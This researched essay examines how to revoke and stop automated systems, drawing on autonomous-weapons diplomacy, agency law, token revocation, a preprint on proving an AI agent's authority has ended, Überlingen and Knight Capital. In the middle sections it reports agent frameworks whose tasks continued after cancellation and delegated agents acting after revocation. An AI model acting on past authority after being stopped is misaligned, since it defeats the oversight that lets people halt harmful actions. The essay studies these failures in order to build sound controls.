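The expert group formally adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting. The report characterises autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgment to ensure that their use complies with the law of armed conflict, and describes measures for exercising both. It also covers reducing risks and holding people accountable.

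Human Rights Watch welcomed these elements but considered the report significantly watered down, and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of predictability is probably the most serious for human control, because a commander who does not approve individual strikes has to rely on knowing in advance roughly what the weapon will do.

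Brazil told the same meeting that the report had also diluted the prohibitions. The December draft had stated that existing law forbids autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, but the final version did not recognise this. The chair had already deleted a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records his reasons. Some states objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

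It is less clear what happened to the measures for controlling a weapon after launch. Hours before the adoption, Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters. A week later, France said the report lacked, among other elements, limits on a system's ability to change its own parameters, so the group probably removed or weakened those limits at the last moment. The draft still included deactivation on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, urged states to keep it. Neither the chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's later list of cuts mentions the deactivation clause, so neither establishes whether states agreed that someone must be able to switch these weapons off.

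Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the chair, Brazil and the United States all spoke afterwards of "control and human judgment". The difference may also matter because this wording leaves more room to argue that software can supply the control.

The characterisation, however, seems broad. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A Patriot would therefore probably count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew approves every shot, because it has an automatic mode. He also distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have selected and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. A missile that a commander sends to find tanks falls within the characterisation, but one she sends against a specific column of tanks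 she has identified may fall outside it.

### A mandate to "develop" an instrument

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that the text could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

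The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews reports that the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The proposed bans would therefore depend partly on whether commanders can foresee a weapon's effects. The September report no longer addresses this question by name.

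Support for a treaty grew during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign organizations, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and by early September there were 76. In October, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. At the conference, the coalition counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few can block what most of the others want.

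The United States opposed binding rules. In September its delegation praised the group's work on control and human judgment, and asked for more time to clarify how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also wanted states to share their practices voluntarily. This position fits the Pentagon's directive, since each military would still decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

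Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that Russian objections to procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled in November.

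Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and would not become the basis for a treaty. It interpreted control and human judgment as not requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Many treaty supporters could accept this point, because the limits in the December draft do not depend on such control either. But Turkey also denied that these terms set any standard beyond existing law, which would leave them with little independent effect.

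Opponents of agreed limits reasonably point out that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon a state uses. However, that law does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may operate, how many targets it may attack or whether someone must be able to stop it. Each state that decides these things for itself may do so carelessly, and the civilians at risk have no say. Agreed limits would at least give other states something definite to check, although a weapon's software is much harder to inspect than its range or explosives.

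Singapore objected in September, on more practical grounds, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build these weapons stayed out. Treaty supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. States banned anti-personnel mines through a separate process in 1997. Most of the world joined that treaty, but Russia and the United States never did, and several European countries bordering Russia began to withdraw in 2025.

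## How revocability can be specified

The draft on autonomous weapons called for "timely" deactivation without defining the term. A contract under which the region "may terminate the hospital system at any time" is about as vague, because it doesn't specify who may give the order, how long the system may keep placing patients afterwards, or who then takes over placing them.

To turn revocability into something an auditor can check, a specification has to fill in seven items.

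| Item | Question | A possible answer for the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may revoke? | The board; the medical director may suspend for 48 hours |
| Grounds | For what reasons? | Any reason for the board; suspected danger to patients for the director |
| Scope | What ends? | The whole system, one hospital's part in it, or one type of patient |
| Time | How soon must it end? | Within five minutes of the order |
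| Proof | How does the holder know that it has ended? | Every hospital confirms that it now rejects the system's placements, and engineers account for every message already sent |
| Residual effects | What happens to actions already under way? | Patients in ambulances continue unless a doctor redirects them; all other pending placements lapse |
| Fallback | Who takes over? | Hospitals telephone one another, and staff practise this twice a year |

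The holder, grounds and scope define the power to revoke. Time and proof determine whether anyone can use it before the harm is done, and the last two items determine what patients have to live with afterwards. The burden of revoking must also be bearable, but it has no row of its own because it arises under several items. For example, a large termination fee can make a right to revoke for "any reason" meaningless.

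One unanswered question can make the other answers useless. Without a fallback, revoking the system would leave patients with nobody to place them, so the board would probably never do it. If the board can only revoke the whole system, it may hesitate to act on a fault that affects only children.

Several parties may be able to stop the same delegate, each on different grounds. In *Delegation Rights*, a user who lets a software agent operate her online account can end its authority, but the platform may also refuse to admit it. The paper proposes that a platform should lose its general veto over agents that meet verifiable standards, including revocability, but should still be able to exclude agents that don't. The region could likewise revoke a delegate's authority for any reason, while Hospital 7 might be able to refuse placements only if it thought them unsafe.

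### Ending authority and undoing its effects

Revocation governs what a delegate may do afterwards. Suppose the board revokes the system's authority when the woman with the broken hip is already in a bed at Hospital 7. Even a completely successful revocation can leave her there. Moving her to Hospital 3 would require a new decision, an ambulance and a free bed, and a second journey might do her more harm than staying.

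Other effects are irreversible. The board can't make the software firm's staff forget patient data they have read, or give a patient back the hour she spent on the road. A specification for "cancelling" the system's actions should therefore set out which actions someone can still reverse, who will reverse them and who will pay.

Revoking a system's authority can make its past decisions harder to reverse. If only the system has a record of where it sent each patient, switching it off may remove the best tool for finding them. The region could instead end the system's power to make new placements and allow it only to report past ones.

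### What agency law settles

Agency law has dealt with most of the seven items for human agents. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules, which courts often follow although they are not legislation. A principal can end an agent's authority, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, by telling the agent. If a homeowner promises an estate agent six months to sell her house but tells the agent to stop after one, the agent can no longer sell it for her, though she may have to pay damages for breaking her promise.

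If this rule applied to the region, the board could take back the system's authority next week and argue about compensation later. A twenty-year contract tends to merge those two questions. But the rule is only a model here, because it defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else. That excludes the software, and a court might treat the firm as an ordinary supplier. Damages could also be so high that the board would never revoke that authority.

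The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose a borrower authorises a lender to sell her shares if she fails to repay a loan. If she could revoke that power the day before the sale, it would not protect the lender. Unless the parties agree otherwise, revoking it therefore has no effect, and the power lasts until she pays the debt, the lender gives it up, or using it becomes illegal or impossible.

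The exception depends on whose interests the power serves. An ordinary agent uses it for the principal, who can dismiss him, while the lender holds it to protect itself. A software firm might try to use the exception by lending the region the money for the system and taking the right to run it as security. A court might well refuse to treat a public body's power over patients as collateral, but the region should still rule out such an arrangement in the contract.

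Revocation takes effect between principal and agent once the agent has notice of it, but the agent may still be able to bind the principal in dealings with outsiders who have not heard. The American Law Institute calls this power apparent authority. It lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe, from the principal's conduct, that the agent is still authorised. Suppose the region revokes the system's authority on Monday but tells only the software firm. On Tuesday the system reserves twenty beds at a private hospital that has worked with it for years. The region would probably have to pay for them.

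Under *Termination Of Agency* in the 2010 edition of the California Civil Code, a transaction made in good faith similarly bound the principal if the other party had no actual knowledge of the revocation. This might protect a hospital that had overlooked an email it ought to have read, whereas the Restatement requires the hospital's belief to have still been reasonable. Under either rule, the region needs a list of everyone who relies on the system and a way to notify them all at once.

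Agents can also appoint subagents if they are authorized to. A subagent acts for both the original principal and the agent who appointed her, and that agent is responsible for what she does. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants her to act. A subagent who hasn't heard about a revocation may therefore keep her authority for a while, so notice has to reach everyone in the chain.

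A human agent's authority also ends, without anyone revoking it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. A courier hired to deliver flowers to a wedding should stop if he learns that the couple have called it off. Software stops in such cases only if an engineer has anticipated them, so a specification for the hospital system needs to list them as grounds for revocation. For example, the system might automatically suspend placements at a hospital that has an outbreak of infection.

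### Withdrawn consent and recalled votes

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. European data protection authorities' 2020 guidelines give the example of a music festival that asks ticket buyers to agree to marketing with a click but makes them phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. Withdrawal ends the permission but doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

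Comparing the steps needed to adopt a system with those needed to end it is useful well beyond data protection. If a simple majority of the board adopted the hospital system, a contract that requires two thirds to end it deserves suspicion. But requiring only that leaving be as easy as adopting can be too weak a standard. If the region took eighteen months to choose the system, that standard would allow an exit that takes just as long, even though a dangerous system should be much easier to stop than to adopt.

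Liquid democracy applies revocation to votes. Each voter can vote directly or delegate her vote to someone else, who can delegate it further, and she can recall it whenever she likes. Germany's Pirate Party used software called LiquidFeedback to make decisions in this way. Suppose Ana delegates her vote to Ben, who delegates both votes to Chloe, so that Chloe casts three votes including her own:

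- If Ana recalls her vote before the poll closes, Chloe is left with two.
- If Ben recalls his delegation, Chloe is left with one, because Ana's vote reached her only through Ben.
- If either of them acts after the poll closes, the result stands.

Ana can revoke her delegation without giving a reason, and she can then simply vote herself. But she has to know that her vote ended up with Chloe and how Chloe intends to use it. She can also withdraw only her own vote, so if a thousand other people have delegated to Chloe, Ana can't end Chloe's influence over decisions that bind Ana. A patient who could withdraw only her own case from the hospital system would be in much the same position.

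These legal and political models clearly define the holder and the grounds, but they cover little about proof. When an agent is one person, telling him to stop is usually enough, but a software permission may exist in dozens of copies, and some may belong to programs the principal has never heard of.

### Expiry, token revocation and delegation chains

Engineers can make a system's permission to act temporary. A control server issues a permission that lasts, say, fifteen minutes and renews it for as long as the principal wants the system to continue. The principal revokes the permission by stopping the renewals. This works even if the system ignores every message, provided that the services it uses check the expiry time and their clocks are right. However, a failure of the control server also stops a healthy system.

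Revoking a token can be a faster way to withdraw permission. A token is data that a program presents to show that it has permission. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, uses tokens to let a user give one application limited access to her account with another without sharing her password. The service that issued a token can later declare it invalid. This works only if every other service checks with the issuer, or at least doesn't rely on an old answer for long. Otherwise, a service may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked.

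Delegation chains make both methods harder. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that works for a developer and passes part of the task to a ticketing agent. With OAuth, this would take several nested tokens, whose contents are fixed once the service issues them. Ibrahim and Li instead treat each delegation as a condition that the software checks at every request, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". The scope must narrow at each step, so the ticketing agent can never receive more than the coding agent had.

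Their system stores these relations as a graph of users, agents and resources. An agent may act only if the graph contains a suitable path from the user to the agent and the conditions along that path hold. If the developer deletes her link to the coding agent, the ticketing agent also fails its next check, unless another path authorises it. This design works well for future requests, but a job that has already passed its check and is waiting in a queue may never be checked again.

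Zhou and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that checking the initial request is not enough. An agent further down a chain of agents can carry on after the one above it has changed its plan, a delayed operation can run after its approval is no longer valid, and a program may repeat a request because it never learned whether the first attempt worked. They recommend that tests of agents examine both what the agents were seen to do and which unauthorised effects remain possible.

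Technical permission and legal authority can also differ. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper uses this point to support its own architecture, but the point holds without it. If the board ends the system's authority at nine o'clock and the last permission expires at a quarter past, any placements made in between are technically valid but legally unauthorised. Conversely, an engineer with the right password could shut the system down without the legal authority to do so. The specification should therefore state who must turn the board's decision into a command, and by when.

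### Why a stopped program may still act

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, proposed a way to prove that a software agent's authority has ended. They argue that the usual signs of a successful stop prove much less than they seem to:

| Sign | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancelled task | It received the request and may have tried to stop | Work that it had already passed on continues |
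| The agent's process has ended | One program is no longer running | A timer, a queue or a remote service acts later |
| The issuer has revoked a token | Services that check with the issuer reject that token | A second token derived from it works, or a job accepted earlier goes ahead |

All of these signs can appear while the authority remains in effect. Suppose the hospital system has provisionally reserved a bed and sent a message asking an outside routing service to confirm it. The region then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program close, but the message is still in the routing service's queue. Ten minutes later the service confirms the bed and sends an ambulance.

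The obvious remedy would be to cut off everything the system ever used. But a neighbouring region may rely on the same routing service under its own authority, and shutting the service down would strand its patients. Zhu and Wang therefore try to end everything that depends on one grant of authority without disturbing work that has independent authorisation. They call the resulting state "quiescence", meaning rest. Their method works roughly as follows:

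1. **Make the cut.** A permanent record retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under that version. The record also fixes the list of places where the old authority could still have an effect, and the list of messages already in transit.
2. **Install the fences.** Every place where an action takes effect, such as a hospital's booking software, begins to reject anything that relies on the retired version. This can't happen everywhere at the moment of the cut, so a hospital may still accept a placement in the meantime. Its software must then issue a receipt showing that it accepted the placement before its own fence went up.
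3. **Account for work in transit.** Each message has a unique identity and must come to exactly one end. A known recipient has accepted it, a fence has rejected it, or it has expired under a deadline that someone enforces.
4. **Move independent work.** A task that the neighbouring region has also authorised can continue, but only after a recorded switch to that region's current authority. The switch can't widen the task. If the task needed both regions' authority from the start, it has to stop.
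5. **Reach a verdict.** A verifier combines the evidence and returns one of three answers.

The cut only stops the old authority from growing, so the region also needs the fences to stop that authority from having any further effect. Without them, the routing service could still confirm the bed after the cut.

Each message needs its own identifier so that it can be tracked between systems. Without one, a message travelling from the hospital system to the routing service can be missed, because the hospital system may correctly report that it has nothing left to send and the routing service that it has received nothing. Comparing the total sent with the total received isn't safe either, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

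The three verdicts are:

- **Quiescent:** all the required evidence is present, and nothing can newly take effect under the retired authority.
- **Not quiescent:** the verifier knows of something still alive, such as an open task or an unanswered message.
- **Indeterminate:** the verifier knows of nothing alive, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

The indeterminate verdict is perhaps the most useful part of the proposal. Many systems treat a lack of response as success once enough time has passed, which Zhu and Wang forbid. Suppose Hospital 4's booking software can neither list its pending placements nor install a fence. It might hold no pending placements, or it might hold one that will go ahead at midnight, and the region cannot observe any difference. A verifier that always reported success would sometimes be wrong, and one that never did would miss the cases in which the authority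 had ended. The verifier should therefore return "indeterminate", and the region should telephone Hospital 4.

A quiescent verdict is also deliberately limited to one grant of authority, so other programs may still be running. It doesn't mean that the task is finished or that anyone has reversed what the system did before the fences were in place. Reversing those actions would be a separate job that needs its own authorisation.

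### Seventeen small tests

Zhu and Wang wrote a program to test the method in 17 cases. The most informative cases all began with the same sequence, in which a worker program scheduled an action, the test intervened, and the worker acknowledged a cancellation before presenting the action where it would take effect.

| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
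| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The action and its timing were the same, so the difference in outcome comes from the fence. The fence also held in two related cases, after a restart and against a second program that had loaded its records before the cut.

The remaining cases tested the accounting and the verdicts. An open task and a message in transit each produced "not quiescent", while an opaque service and a missing fence each produced "indeterminate". In another case, a task moved successfully to a second, independent authority. All 17 outcomes were as expected. A separately written checker produced the same outcomes and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified to test it.

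The tests are decent evidence that the program does what its designers intended, but weak evidence about real deployments. The paper is a preprint. The tests ran on a local program without any network, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. Some cases are named after real kinds of service, but none used an outside service. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and the expected outcomes themselves. They did not test process exit or token revocation alone, so they support their claims about these only by argument.

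Better evidence supports the need for something like this method. Earlier tests of agent frameworks, which Zhu and Wang cite, found tasks that continued after being cancelled, programs that kept running after a timeout, and stopped work that ran again.

The most important limit, which would remain even if the system were built perfectly, is that the proof covers only the registered places where an action can take effect and assumes that the list is complete. If nurses at Hospital 7 copy the system's placements into a spreadsheet every hour and crews follow the spreadsheet, the verdict could be "quiescent" while patients keep arriving. The region would have to look for such workarounds before relying on the verdict. It also might never get a definite verdict, because a single hospital that stayed offline would keep the answer at "indeterminate".

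### How much can happen before the system stops

A deadline such as "five minutes from the order" gives little indication of how much harm a fault could do, because the fault begins before the order. A better measure is an estimate of how many actions could take effect from the start of the fault until the last one goes through.

Suppose a fault makes the hospital system's instructions to crews and wards unreliable, and 20 of them take effect every minute. Staff need 10 minutes to notice the fault and 5 more to decide to revoke. The system's current permission may have 15 minutes left to run. When it expires, 40 pending instructions that crews and wards have already accepted still take effect.

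actions after the fault begins = rate × (detection + decision + expiry) + queue

20 × (10 + 5 + 15) + 40 = 640

The total of 640 is a maximum, because some of the instructions will be right despite the fault and the decision may come just before the permission expires. If the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the 15 minutes, the average wait is 7.5 minutes and the average total is 490. The region should still plan for 640. If a clerk needed five minutes to check and correct each instruction, 640 of them would take more than 53 hours.

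Each design choice below changes the original arrangement on its own.

| Design choice | Term it reduces | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic alarm detects the fault | Detection, from 10 minutes to 2 | 480 |
| The duty officer may suspend the system without asking anyone | Decision, from 5 minutes to 1 | 560 |
| Permissions last a much shorter time | Expiry, from 15 minutes to 3 | 400 |
| The software limits how many instructions take effect | Rate, from 20 a minute to 10 | 340 |
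| Crews and wards accept fewer instructions in advance | Queue, from 40 to 10 | 610 |
| Every receiver installs a fence and drops waiting instructions | Expiry, from 15 minutes to 1, and queue, from 40 to 0 | 320 |

The alarm, the officer's power to suspend, the lower rate and the fences would together reduce the maximum to 10 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 40. Each has a drawback. A sensitive alarm will sometimes stop a healthy system and make the hospitals go back to using the telephone. Permissions that last three minutes need renewing twenty times an hour, and a four-minute failure of the control server would stop all placements. A lower rate makes patients wait on ordinary days. Dropping instructions that crews have already accepted could leave an ambulance without a destination, so the fallback has to be ready first.

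Even with a stop button that worked instantly and emptied the queue, 300 instructions would still take effect while staff noticed the fault and decided what to do. Those instructions make up nearly half of the exposure in this example. Buyers ask suppliers how fast the system stops because suppliers control that part, but the answer doesn't cover the time before anyone gives the order.

Detection is also the hardest term to limit. Staff would soon notice a fault that sent every patient to the same hospital, but they might take months to notice one that added ten minutes to the journeys of patients from a single district. At 20 instructions a minute, each day of delay adds 28,800 instructions, so the fifteen minutes until a permission expires hardly matter. For faults of this kind, the region would gain more from checking outcomes regularly than from a faster switch.

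## Stopping a system on which many parties act together

Once the region finds a fault, it has to stop the hospital system while crews and wards are still relying on it. When many parties follow one plan, a party that abandons its part can harm those still following the plan, even if it has a good reason.

### A game with two ambulances

Suppose crews A and B each carry a patient, and Hospitals 3 and 7 each have one free bed. Hospital 3 is nearer to both crews. The system sends B there and A to Hospital 7. The table scores each result out of 10 for each patient, listing A's patient first. If both crews arrive at the same hospital, either patient may have to wait or travel again, so both score 2.

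| | B goes to Hospital 3 | B goes to Hospital 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Hospital 3 | 2, 2 | 10, 8 |
| A goes to Hospital 7 | 8, 10 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game, in which each crew's best choice depends on what the other does. It has two good outcomes, and in each, neither crew can do better by changing course alone. If A ignores its placement and drives to Hospital 3 without telling anyone, its patient drops from 8 to 2 and B's from 10 to 2. B's patient loses more, although her crew followed the plan.

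Let p be the probability that B goes to Hospital 7. A's patient can then expect:

- at Hospital 3: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- at Hospital 7: 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p

Hospital 3 is better for A's patient only if p is above 3/7 (about 43%), and better for the two patients together only if p is above 50%. When p is between those figures, A's override helps A's patient on average but harms B's patient by more. If A tells B about the change, B can change too, and the result is as good as the original plan. An override also does no harm if it uses something nobody else needs, such as one of many free beds at Hospital 5.

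The game helps to separate four ways of stopping:

| Act | What happens in the game | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Local override | A changes one journey, and the system stays in charge | None if B's bed stays free, or if B hears in time to change too |
| Exit by one party | A's ambulance company leaves and picks its own hospitals | B can no longer predict where A will go |
| General pause | Both crews wait while the duty officer checks the plan | B loses time but does not arrive at a full hospital |
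| Collective revocation | Both crews switch to placement by telephone at the same moment | None if both have the same new plan |

If A left and then tossed a coin to pick its hospital, B's patient could expect a score of at most 6, instead of 10. A pause would avoid this, but it only works if waiting is safe. A patient with a broken hip can wait a few minutes in an ambulance, but one with a heart attack cannot, and aircraft cannot wait at all.

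### Half of each plan at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns crews about nearby traffic. If a collision threatens, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

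The German air accident investigator reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | A controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | As the Tupolev begins to descend, TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend, which the Boeing crew does |
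| 33 | A pilot on the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and wrongly places the Boeing on the Tupolev's right |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

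The controller knew nothing of the TCAS instructions and assumed that the Boeing would stay level. If each crew scores 1 for a safe passage and 0 for a collision, the situation looks like this, with the Tupolev first:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends | 1, 1 (the controller's plan) | 0, 0 |
| Tupolev climbs | 1, 1 (probably) | 1, 1 (the TCAS plan) |

According to BFU, the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either the controller's plan or TCAS's would therefore have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's override was real by the counterfactual test, and also fatal, because it changed what the Tupolev did.

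The Tupolev crew had reasons for its choice. Its flight manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. International rules let pilots use their best judgement and did not deal clearly with conflicts between air traffic control and TCAS. Unlike the Boeing crew, the Tupolev crew had not practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

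The controller was also working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had shut down the main telephone system and removed the visual collision warning from his display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to him.

TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Here both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart. Engineers later improved this part of the software, and European rules required existing airliners to carry the new version from December 2015.

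### Which instruction prevails

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller tells them. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the present European rule for ACAS, the general name for systems such as TCAS. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. BAZL, the Swiss aviation office, restated this duty in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

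According to an ACAS II Bulletin for pilots and controllers, pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, and must then obey the advisory. A traffic advisory alone does not entitle them to start a manoeuvre of their own. Once the danger has passed, they return to the controller's instructions.

This rule puts a machine's instruction above a person's in a matter of life and death. One reason is that TCAS often has fresher information. SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023) notes that TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much more often than even the best radar. The other reason is that the crew of the other aircraft is probably following the matching instruction, so a crew that departs from its own would make that manoeuvre dangerous even if the controller had better information.

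The exception for the aircraft's safety is narrow. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, holds that an advisory takes priority over everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2013), warned that some manuals could lead crews to think they may disregard an advisory because of what they see outside the aircraft.

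A right to override any automated instruction would therefore be a mistake in a system like this. People still have control, since they write the priority rule and can change it, and pilots can refuse an advisory that would fly them into a mountain. But during those few seconds neither the controller nor the pilots may replace the common plan with a better one of their own. Similarly, an ambulance crew could have the right to refuse a placement because a road has flooded, but not because they would have ranked the hospitals differently.

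Pilots often fail to follow the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that, in radar data covering nine million flight hours over Europe, crews followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they made no adequate response or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still not following almost a third of advisories correctly. The underlying study, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings only. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, adds that 34% of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

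If a third of crews still respond wrongly after 12 seconds, and crews act independently, both crews respond correctly in fewer than half of encounters (0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45). Most of these failures cause no harm, because TCAS issues advisories early and many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. But Learmount describes a later incident much like Überlingen, in which a Boeing 767 crew obeyed a controller's instruction to climb instead of a TCAS instruction to descend. The other crew followed its TCAS instruction to climb, and the aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

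### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Regulators have written unusually detailed rules on stopping automated share trading, where a fault can spread within seconds. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

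In late July 2012, a technician at Knight missed one of eight servers while installing new software for routing customers' orders. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software marked certain orders with a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the program since.

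On 1 August, events went as follows:

1. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts.
2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling without registering that it had finished.
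3. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing linked the limit to the software that sent orders, so the trading continued.
4. While trading continued, technicians tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working. Marked orders kept arriving, and now started Power Peg on those servers too.
5. Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes.

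By then, 212 customer orders had led to over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight's net purchases of some stocks came to about $3.5 billion, and its net sales of others came to about $3.15 billion. Knight eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors also got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

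The part of the system that sent orders and the eight servers that received them had to interpret the marker in the same way. At first, one server interpreted it differently from the senders. The technicians then removed the new software from the servers, which seemed cautious because the earlier version had worked. But they left the senders unchanged, so all eight servers now interpreted the marker differently from the senders. The technicians could have avoided this by first stopping the marked orders or disconnecting the router from the market.

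Disconnecting would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought but stopped it from buying more. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. According to the SEC, Knight's technicians lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system.

### What traders must be able to stop

The American market access rule, adopted by the SEC in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

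This rule relies mainly on preventing bad orders, so the machine must stop before anyone has diagnosed the fault. At Knight, a working limit on the firm's account could have halted the orders while staff were still looking for the cause.

Since 2018, EU rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the faulty orders and leave the rest. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for example if the member's equipment fails.

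To stop trading, a firm has to block new orders first and then cancel the waiting ones. Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would not have saved Knight, because it doesn't reverse completed trades and Knight's router would have kept sending new orders.

Even a well-executed stop can harm others if many firms stop at once. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the US futures regulator reported that many automated traders had paused or withdrawn as prices moved sharply. Each firm had good reason to protect itself, but together they left so few buyers that some shares briefly sold for a cent. In the game's terms, this was exit by many separate parties. A five-second pause in all trading on one important futures market worked better, and prices there began to recover afterwards. But the pause did not cover the share markets, where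 some of the strangest trades came later.

### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

A market-wide circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when an index moves too far from the previous day's close. The American version has three thresholds. China introduced a version in January 2016 with thresholds much closer together.

| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
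| 15-minute halt | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Rise or fall of 5% |
| Closure for the day | Fall of 20% | Rise or fall of 7% |

(In the last 35 minutes of an American trading day, only the 20% threshold applies.)

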